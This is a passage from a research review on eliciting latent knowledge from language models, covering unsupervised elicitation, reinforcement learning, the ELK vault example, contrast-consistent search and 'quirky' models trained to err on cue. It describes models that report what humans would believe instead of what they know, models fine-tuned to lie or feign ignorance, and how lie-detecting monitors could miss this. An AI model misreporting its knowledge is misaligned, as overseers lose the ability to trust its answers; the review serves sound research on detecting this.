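| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (people's labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

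The last task is the best evidence that the method can bring out more than human supervisors know, because people got only about 60% of the pairs right. The TruthfulQA result shows that a base model trained on text full of misconceptions can learn to reject them without anyone telling it which claims are false. However, the researchers could not check whether these Llama models' training text included the test questions.

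They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average score matched that of an assistant trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

The method can find only concepts that stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. It also needs many examples in the prompt, so it doesn't work with long inputs, as they note in a shorter account, *Unsupervised Elicitation*.

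*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses this method and several others as searches for the set of answers to which a model assigns the highest joint probability. These methods are therefore related to sharpening and may share its weakness, because popular beliefs can fit together well and still be wrong.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found failures of this kind. They tested several kinds of probe and a relative of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute. When the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.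 The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics. Someone who uses such a method because no correct labels exist could not easily notice these failures.

### Whether reinforcement learning reveals or creates abilities

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improves models' reasoning more than any of these methods. A model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

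Researchers often test whether a base model already has an ability by giving it many attempts at a problem. If it solves the problem with probability *p* each time, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, a quantity called pass@k. A model that succeeds on 1% of single attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt rate to 60%, the model would seem to have gained an ability if it were judged only by single attempts.

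Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had few attempts at a problem, but that the base models did better when both had many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models gave. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved only after such training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and a single attempt was right 23.5% of the time on average. The paper also found that much longer training produced a modest but real gain in reasoning.

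A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A high pass@k is therefore weak evidence that the base model can reason its way to the answer.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used its trained counterpart's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. That word may work like a prompt that implies a careful writer.

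The base model could evidently carry out most of a good solution once something else had made a few choices for it, but those choices may be the hard part. When the program used the base model's most probable token at the same kind of position, after the same opening, accuracy was only 14.7%. The experiment shows that the models differ mainly in a few decisions, but it doesn't show that the base model knew how to make them.

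In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the allowed length or from being right more often on problems that the original models sometimes solved. Solving problems that the original model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. However, the original models had already learned to write long reasoning, so the comparison is better evidence of what reinforcement learning adds to such models than of what it adds to a model trained only to predict text.

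It may be hard to create an ability with reward alone because, in a common version of the training, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so all the differences are zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by showing models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of their ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. Models can therefore gain new abilities during post-training, but here some of the new information came from the teacher.

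*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers internal evidence that reinforcement learning can build something new in a model. It identifies 13 reasoning-related features that were not appreciably active early in training but became so by the end. A new feature could also be a new way of organising an existing ability, so this doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

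Post-trained models now prove theorems that no person had proved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a system for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude had no human proof to imitate, so a system that began as a text predictor can go beyond what people have written.

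We can't tell from the proof how much of this ability came from prediction. Claude had also had extensive post-training, and Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Separating these contributions would require giving the base model the same guidance and the same amount of computation. Pass@k wouldn't help, because no feasible number of samples from the base model would have produced a proof of 17 million lines, even though a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero.

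*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes asking which solutions a model can reach in practice. On this view, reinforcement learning can help create an ability as part of a larger process that includes search, interaction or new information. The Riemann proof may well be such a case, but the new ability would then belong to the whole process, and we could not infer that the base model already had it.

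## Telling the model's own view apart from its prediction of what people would say

Researchers usually test methods for getting knowledge out of a model on questions whose answers they already know. When nobody knows the answer, a method might return what the model itself takes to be true or what it expects people to say. The two agree on most questions that people can check, so success on those questions doesn't show which one the method returns.

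### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. The system's predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A second model learns how people would judge the predicted video, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

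Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera keep showing it. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly forecast it correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the system to report facts like the tampering.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it will still answer honestly in cases they can't follow. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly. A direct translator puts the predictor's own information about the diamond into words. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe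 after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Label from a human judge | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | An empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens | A photograph with visible tape | Gone | Gone | Gone |
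| A thief takes the diamond and alters the camera's software | The diamond | In the room | Gone | In the room |

Both reporters fit the labels in the first three rows equally well, so they have the same loss there. They differ only in the last row, where the judge's label is wrong. The human simulator has a lower loss than the other reporter if the training set includes such cases, and the same loss if it doesn't.

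A few wrong labels are enough. Suppose judges mislabel 1% of the training questions because of what they can't see. The direct translator then does best by giving each of its answers a probability of 99%, for an average loss of about 0.08 bits. The human simulator can predict the mistakes as well, which brings its loss close to zero. (Random slips wouldn't favour it, because neither reporter could predict them.)

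Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator.

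The title overstates the second result. The proof assumes that training favours none of the systems that perform equally well. Real training does favour some, for instance those that are easy to reach from where the model starts, and nobody knows which reporter it favours. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that use a model's activations to choose between the two reporters. It does show that perfect answers in training can't guarantee honest ones later.

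### Attempts to favour the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work in the worst case. One person proposed a method, and another tried to describe a situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. A failure found this way shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software and the observers don't think of that one, a reporter that copies the observers will give the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relied on physics no person understands.

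Another approach is to penalise complexity. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world, while a direct translator seems to need only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that dictionary could be very long. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, answering even "How many people are in the room?" takes a complicated translation. Christiano and colleagues had more hope for penalising computation time, because a direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. They could not rule out that a cleverly chosen training set would make this work.

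The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that compares two situations with the same predicted video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ. But an answer can depend on what happened without stating it. For example, a reporter that said "Yes" in one case and "Yes, it is" in the other would pass a version of this test that counted any difference in wording.

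### Why text prediction makes this harder

The vault's predictor learned from video, so a human simulator would have to learn how people think from the labels. A language model has already learned to predict what people write. Its training rewarded it for representing something very close to what people would say about a question, so this may already be in the activations before anyone trains a reporter. If so, the argument that a human simulator is the more complicated of the two is much weaker.

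Christiano and colleagues thought language models might become harder to understand as they reached and surpassed human abilities. If so, it would be less and less clear whether the models' words explained their own beliefs or predicted a human's. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes someone who trains a model with a list of correct answers. Training on this list doesn't favor telling the truth over telling the questioner what the questioner thinks is true. Asking the model whether it is now completely honest doesn't help, because it would say yes either way.

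### Burns's case that a predictor would represent the truth

In 2022 the AI researcher Collin Burns argued, more hopefully, that a future text predictor with superhuman knowledge would probably represent whether a statement is true even when no person could judge it. He and his colleagues had just introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a representation of truth in a model's activations without using labels.

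His argument starts from a prompt of very hard questions, each followed by the right answer. If the model knows the answers too, it should predict that the next answer will also be right. To do that, it has to track whether the text so far has been true, just as it tracks whether a review has been positive.

The evidence from such a prompt can build up quickly. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and ordinary writers can only guess. The model initially assigns a one-in-a-million chance that this writer knows the answers. Each right answer doubles the odds, so after 20 of them the odds are about even, and the next answer has about a 76% chance of being right. After 30, the chance that the writer knows the answers is above 99.9%. The model can make this inference only if it works out the answers itself, both to check the earlier ones and to predict the next.

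This shows that tracking the truth would help on such a prompt, but not that training teaches a model to do it, because people can't write long runs of right answers to questions that nobody can answer. On questions that people can answer, the true answer and the accepted one are usually the same, so the model could do equally well by tracking whether the writer says what educated people say. To learn to track the truth itself, the model would need text that depends on facts the writer didn't need to understand, such as measurements, sports results and the outcomes of experiments. There is a lot of such text, but it rarely takes the form of a claim followed by a verdict.

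Burns had three worries about applying his method to such a model. The least serious, he thought, was that the method was still unreliable. He was more concerned that the model might represent a great deal about the world without connecting it to sentences. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess far better than people, presumably has concepts that nobody has put into words, and a text predictor might likewise never compute whether a given sentence is true. His last worry was that the model would also represent what a human would say, and that the method would find that instead of the model's own view. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented only what a human would say, or something roughly like it. If so, a method that classified statements very well on those models might still find only human opinion in a better one.

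### Few candidates and a way to choose

Burns responded to the last worry by proposing that a model would consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth. It might be useful to represent whether a claim is true and whether people think it is. It would rarely be useful to represent whether Bill Gates thinks so, unless the prompt mentioned him. One could search for features that follow the logic of truth, so that a claim and its negation get opposite values, and then for further features uncorrelated with those already found. Burns expected to have to choose among roughly two to eight candidates, though he thought even a thousand would be manageable.

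What the candidates represent may be a bigger problem than how many there are. Canavan and colleagues argue that researchers have often tested these methods on data in which nothing is more prominent than truth, which makes the methods look better than they are. In their own test with political statements, most methods found political leaning instead of truth. A claim and its negation usually appeal to opposite sides, so leaning follows the same simple logic as truth, and Burns's search would have to list it as a candidate too.

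Burns suggested telling the model's own belief apart from human opinion by using questions that only a superhuman model could answer. People don't know the answers, so the feature for human opinion should be close to 50/50 between true and false, while the feature for the model's belief should strongly favor one of them.

This works only if people recognize when they don't know the answer. For most of history, nearly everyone who thought about it was sure that the Sun moves around the Earth. In a model that predicted those people well, the human-opinion feature would show high confidence, even though the question was far beyond their knowledge.

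| Question | Human-opinion feature | Model's own belief | Does the 50/50 test tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and the model both know | Confident and right | Confident and right | No |
| People admit ignorance, the model knows | Near 50/50 | Confident and right | Yes |
| People are confidently wrong, the model knows | Confident and wrong | Confident and right | No |
| Neither knows | Near 50/50 | Near 50/50 | No |

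In the third row the features disagree, but we can't tell from their confidence which one represents the model's own view and which one represents its prediction of what people would say. The questions in this row are also the ones where we would most want the model's own view.

People can also give consistent answers when they are doing little better than guessing. In the blog-post task from Wen and colleagues, people were right about only 60% of the pairs, but their labels were perfectly consistent. They had to choose an answer, so their consistency doesn't show how sure they felt. But a feature that predicted their labels could be consistent and confident while being only weakly related to the truth.

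Researchers could restrict the test to questions on which people would clearly admit ignorance, such as the result of a measurement that nobody has made. This would rule out a feature that represents ordinary human opinion, but not one that represents what an overconfident expert would say. It also wouldn't show that the remaining candidate is right. To check that, researchers would have to make the measurement for at least a sample of the questions, then assume that the feature represents the same thing on questions where no measurement is possible.

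Burns also considered a candidate that represents what a hostile AI would say. Such an AI would have to keep track of when it was lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from the activations that represent the AI than from those that represent the model's own belief. Burns hoped to use this difference to tell the two apart. He described all of this as a rough sketch, and it depends on several guesses about how future models will work.

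### How simple the truth is to decode

In a reply to Burns, Paul Christiano, one of the three people behind the vault example, agreed that a capable model would continue a run of right answers and would in some sense represent the truth. He thought the crux was whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode from the activations than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimises the loss".

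If truth lies along a single direction in the model's activations, an honest reporter can be a linear probe, which needs only 4,096 weights and a constant for a vector of 4,096 numbers. A reporter that minimises the loss has to predict what the judges will notice and believe, which would normally take more parameters. Christiano wrote that if truth does lie along a single direction, it should be fairly easy to extract the model's beliefs, and ordinary training on human labels might do it as long as it favoured simple solutions. So he didn't think the choice between methods with and without labels was the central issue, and he saw methods without labels mainly as a check on the others.

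Christiano was less sure that truth would be so easy to read once a model understood things that people don't, because there is no obvious reason for such a model to represent its knowledge in terms of sentences. This is Burns's second worry, and the one that concerned Christiano most. He suggested testing the methods on systems such as Go programs, which have never learned from true sentences.

Christiano still thought it more likely than not that truth would be simpler to decode, at least for some time after models passed human level. Burns gave his own hypothesis a probability of about 75 to 80%, but the two figures are for different claims. Burns's hypothesis also counted as true if the model didn't represent truth by default but could easily be made to with a suitable prompt or a small change in training. Most of his confidence came from that addition.

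Christiano thought that if truth had a very simple representation, other truth-like features would not be a big problem, because stricter consistency tests would exclude them. That is plausible for a reporter that has to calculate what will look true. It is less convincing for a text predictor, in which human opinion may be as simple to read as truth, or simpler. We can't use simplicity to choose between two directions that each take 4,096 weights. Consistency tests might distinguish them, since people's opinions often contradict one another across enough related questions, but a false theory can also be consistent if its believers have worked it out carefully.

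### Whether a predictor has a view of its own

All of this assumes that a predictor has beliefs of its own, separate from those of the people it predicts. In 2022, a researcher who writes as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, gave an influential account that casts doubt on this. It treats a model such as GPT-3 as a simulator. The laws of physics govern rocks as well as people with opposite goals, but have no goals themselves. Similarly, the model supplies rules for how text continues, and the characters in the text have the beliefs and aims. When someone asks the model a question, it outputs what would come next in a text containing that question, which need not be an honest attempt to answer.

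janus rejects the idea that there must be somebody behind the characters who enjoys playing them. A being that wanted to predict text well should also want the text to be easy to predict, and would steer it that way if it could. Pre-training gives a model no reason to do this, because the model's own outputs never become part of the text it has to predict. The argument is a good one against a hidden actor with goals, but having a view about whether Paris is in France doesn't require any goals. janus also accepts that GPT stores a vast amount of knowledge, and that no prompt is guaranteed to bring out the best of it.

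Yudkowsky's account of the model as a predictor, which he used to argue that it can exceed the people it learns from, leaves more room for such a view. Consider again the model that has to predict a pupil's answer to 47 + 38 and gives 85 a probability of 80% and 75 a probability of 20%. It is not simulating either kind of pupil at that moment. It is weighing both, using information that neither of them has. A simulated pupil appears only when a program samples one of the two answers and the text continues from there. (The two accounts are easier to reconcile if "simulation" refers to this process of generating text and not to how the model computes each prediction.)

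Even so, those probabilities don't make 85 the model's own answer. Under the loss, it is only the answer that one kind of pupil gives. Its use elsewhere might set it apart. If a shop sells 47 apples and then 38, its stock falls by 85 regardless of what anyone believes about carrying. janus mentions tokens of this kind, such as the year in a timestamp, which are better described as reports about the world than as the actions of a character.

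This suggests a testable definition. A model has its own view on a question if it uses the same representation of the answer to predict experts' statements, liars' statements and instrument readings. Changing that representation should then change all of these predictions, with the liar's moving in the opposite direction to the expert's. A model might fail this test and still predict well by using separate methods for different kinds of text. The route models that represented their location but didn't consistently use it suggest that this can happen.

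There is some evidence that certain facts are more firmly fixed in a model than others. Sturgeon and colleagues discuss earlier research which found that further training can implant false beliefs that behave much like a model's genuine knowledge, but that those contradicting basic facts about the world remain fragile. This would be surprising if a model could adopt any belief equally easily to suit the character it was playing. However, nearly all writers agree on basic facts, so we can't tell from this result whether the fragility reflects what the model takes to be true or only what almost everyone says.

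### The beliefs of an assistant

People mostly talk to post-trained assistants. Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model of these assistants, in which pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it makes sense to ask what the Assistant believes, as one might ask about a character in a novel, but they are more cautious about attributing beliefs to the language model that simulates the character.

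A model's own view can differ from its prediction of what people would say. In one of Marks and colleagues' examples, researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it then also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Marks and colleagues explain that the training made the Assistant more likely to be someone from the nineteenth century. Training on bird names is unlikely to have erased the current number of states from the model. Sturgeon and colleagues use truth probes to study the same distinction, comparing claims that people of a past era believed with claims that those people would also have considered false. If a model playing someone from that era had adopted the character's beliefs and was not merely reciting them, the probes should rate the first kind of claim as truer than the second.

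Wrong answers can therefore have more than one source. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50 °C, the author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it too. Marks and colleagues add a third possibility, that the author chose the number for some other purpose, such as sending the reader a coded message. Only this third case would count against their account. Someone trying to elicit latent knowledge mainly needs to distinguish the first two, because an author who shares the mistake has no better answer to give.

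Post-training also makes a model's probabilities harder to interpret as predictions. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin, then ask a question about dice if it landed heads or request a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text rather than reply to it. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Something about the Assistant's preferences had affected the prediction of an event outside its control, so the 88% is clearly not an estimate of how coins land.

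Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether the language model has goals of its own. The possibilities range from a model that has its own goals and only plays the Assistant to a neutral model, where all the goals belong to the character. The coin result rules out a model that merely predicts text, but it fits a neutral model if the Assistant's traits affect the rest of what the model writes. Marks and colleagues also observe that post-trained models given text outside a dialogue usually continue it much as base models do. They see no sign of a consistent purpose in these continuations, which counts against the idea that the model has its own goals.

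Even an honest Assistant might not tell people what the model knows. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who sincerely doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. A monitor that looks for signs of lying might catch the first model but would find nothing in the second, because Bob isn't lying. Someone who wanted the Olympic results from the second model would have to get it to simulate Alice again, or read the results from its activations if it still computes them while simulating Bob.

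## Reading answers from a model's activations: methods and results

An ordinary probe is trained on statements that people have labeled true or false, but people can't label statements when they don't know the answer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method behind Burns's argument that a text predictor would represent the truth, needs only the questions, not labels. Later methods either train on labeled easy questions and apply the result to hard ones, or train a second model to describe activations in words.

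### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, take yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and write each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so one text is true and the other false. They run the model on both texts and save the activations at the last token.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from that of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one number in the activations averages 5 over the "Yes" texts and 1 over the "No" texts, and for the question about cats it is 6.1 with "Yes" and 0.3 with "No". Subtracting the averages leaves 1.1 and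 −0.7, which is how far this question is from the average for each ending.

A linear probe turns these normalised activations into *p*(*x*⁺), the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and *p*(*x*⁻), the probability that the "No" text is true. If the probe gives this number a weight of 2 and ignores all the others, the probabilities are σ(2.2) = 0.90 and σ(−1.4) = 0.20. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average over all pairs of

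(*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. A probe could satisfy this term by always giving 0.5 for both, so the second term penalizes the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero.

| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
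| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To get an answer, the researchers average *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which means yes.

The second row has the same loss but gives the opposite answer, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This requires labels, and it means no probe could score below 50%. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using claims joined by "and", but didn't use it for their main results.

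The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They adjusted the cut-off so that each model gave both answers equally often, which makes the comparison with the models' own outputs fairly strict.

| Model | Accuracy of the output | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
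| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The often-quoted advantage of 4 percentage points is an average over five models. It leaves out the sixth, T0, because T0 had trained on nine of the ten datasets. With T0 included, the advantage falls to about 1 point. Of the five, only GPT-J simply predicts text from left to right, and its accuracy of 61.7% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

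Burns and colleagues also began some prompts with wrongly answered questions, to see whether the models would go on answering wrongly. Most did not, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A method for finding latent knowledge should stay accurate in this way when a model's output becomes less accurate. But the result comes from one model, which its developers had trained further to answer questions.

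### Other features that fit the same loss

A deeper problem is that each question has its own loss, so a probe could follow the first row of the loss table for some questions and the second row for others, in any pattern, without changing the total. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any division of the questions into two groups, there is a probe with zero loss that separates them. This probe has *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*, where *h* is 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest. The groups could even be questions with an odd and an even number of letters.

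A linear probe may be unable to express most of these divisions, and training may never find them. The division that training does find depends on what is prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the prompts, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

They first added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that CCS probes had to classify as positive or negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Next, they described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and inserted a randomly chosen opinion from her about each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's.

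In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice naming the topics of texts correctly, except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt then presented a new text about a company without stating Alice's opinion of it. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. Other methods that used no labels mostly gave the right topic.

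The probes may not have found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the experiment with her stated opinion, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the last word of the prompt matched the word in her opinion. The experiment with companies is harder to explain this way because it had no stated opinion to match, but its result was less consistent.

The researchers found that CCS mostly agreed with a much simpler method, which finds the direction in which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. That method doesn't use logical consistency, so most of CCS's performance seems to come from the paired texts, and the loss adds little. On clean data, the direction of greatest variation often separates right answers from wrong ones, which would explain why CCS did fairly well in 2022.

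Burns expected to choose among perhaps two to eight features that behave like truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and all of these beliefs could be consistent under negation. Their experiments show that one sentence about Alice can be enough to make the wrong feature prominent, but they don't settle how many such features a model has.

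*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the way CCS normalises activations. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and CCS then treats the next most prominent one as knowledge. The paper proposes grouping similar activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. With the film reviews, subtracting separate averages for the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts would remove the difference between them. Cluster normalisation is unlikely to help with a widely shared misconception, because the prompts would contain no such marker to cluster by.

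### Models trained to err on cue

To compare methods, researchers need models that write wrong answers although they very probably hold the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 tasks. The fine-tuned models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob.

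The main test fits a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applies it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. On Alice's questions, the right answer is also the answer the model writes, so a probe could learn to detect either one. These two possibilities are a small-scale version of the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator, with Bob in place of the human judge. On Bob's questions, the right answer can differ from the one the model writes.

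Mallen and colleagues measure how much of the difference between Bob's answers and the right ones a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe trained on Bob's answers had an average AUC of 0.53, the floor, and one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts had an average AUC of 0.87, the ceiling. The best method reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

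| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired texts | 75% | |
| Difference between averages on paired texts | 72% | |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | 68% | |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Direction of greatest variation | 54% | 36% |

Without the jump in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%. The methods that don't need labels did worse than those that do, and worse still when the researchers trained them on all the questions, as their inventors had intended. They could also be sensitive to wording. When the researchers phrased a task in many different ways, the share CCS recovered from one model fell from 67% to about zero, while the best method with labels fell only from 87% to 83%. When they ended every version with the same question, whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered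 52%.

Results also depended on the layer. Probes on early layers found little. Those on middle layers usually followed the right answer even in Bob's prompts, but some on later layers switched to Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer where the probe's AUC on Alice's questions is at least 95% as far above chance as it is on the best layer. If the best AUC is 0.90, or 0.40 above chance, this is the first layer to reach 0.88. Choosing this layer requires no labels for Bob's questions.

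The model's last layer still encoded the right answer. A probe trained on that layer with correct labels for Bob's prompts did almost as well as one trained on Alice's. Probes on late layers failed because Alice's questions were not enough to determine which of two directions to use.

Bob's rules differ in a way that affects whether a model needs the right answer to predict his mistakes. The table shows the best method's results on hard questions for four of the tasks.

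| What the model has to judge | Bob's rule | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sum is correct | Accept the true sum with its first digit raised by one | 81% |
| Whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere | Check whether it lies east of Greenwich | 92% |
| Whether a review is positive | Look for any of 2,000 positive words | 92% |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Look for a word such as "not" or "never" | 86% |

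In the addition task, the model needs the true sum to apply Bob's rule, so we would expect to find the sum in its activations. The other three rules don't use the right answer. In those prompts, the name comes before the content the model has to judge, so the model could have skipped computing the right answer. Yet a probe recovered at least as much of it as in the addition task. These models evidently still computed an answer they didn't need for their output.

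Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's answers without identifying the correct ones. They recorded how probes at every layer scored Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual a new question's scores were by comparison. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. The detector probably responded mainly to the change in behaviour rather than to Bob's name, because it did clearly worse on three tasks where the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob.

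EleutherAI, a research group involved in this work, used the same models to test a more elaborate fix for CCS. This version also requires paraphrases of a claim to get similar scores, and it can use human labels when available. The best versions reached an average AUC of 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.63 for taking the difference between the average activations of true and false examples. Requiring opposite scores for a claim and its negation, the idea behind Burns and colleagues' CCS, made the results worse. The team calls the experimental side of the project largely unsuccessful.

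### How planted errors differ from learned ones

These models are a favourable case for probes. Half of their fine-tuning rewards them for giving the right answer to Alice, so they have to keep the computation that produces it. The fine-tuning also leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the share that the best method recovered fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model.

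Misconceptions learned from human text have no cue word, and a model may write "Sydney" as Australia's capital without computing "Canberra". Researchers also know which prompts make a quirky model answer correctly, so they can train a probe on activations from those prompts and test it on others. For a misconception that most writers share, they would first have to find prompts where the model doesn't repeat it.

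Mallen and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect insecure code, which a model may write when a prompt resembles careless work. People could train the probe on programs they are sure about, then use it to check the model's code in harder cases. This application is closer to learned errors because programmers really make these mistakes, but it still assumes that the model represents a flaw while reproducing it.

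### Decoders trained to describe activations

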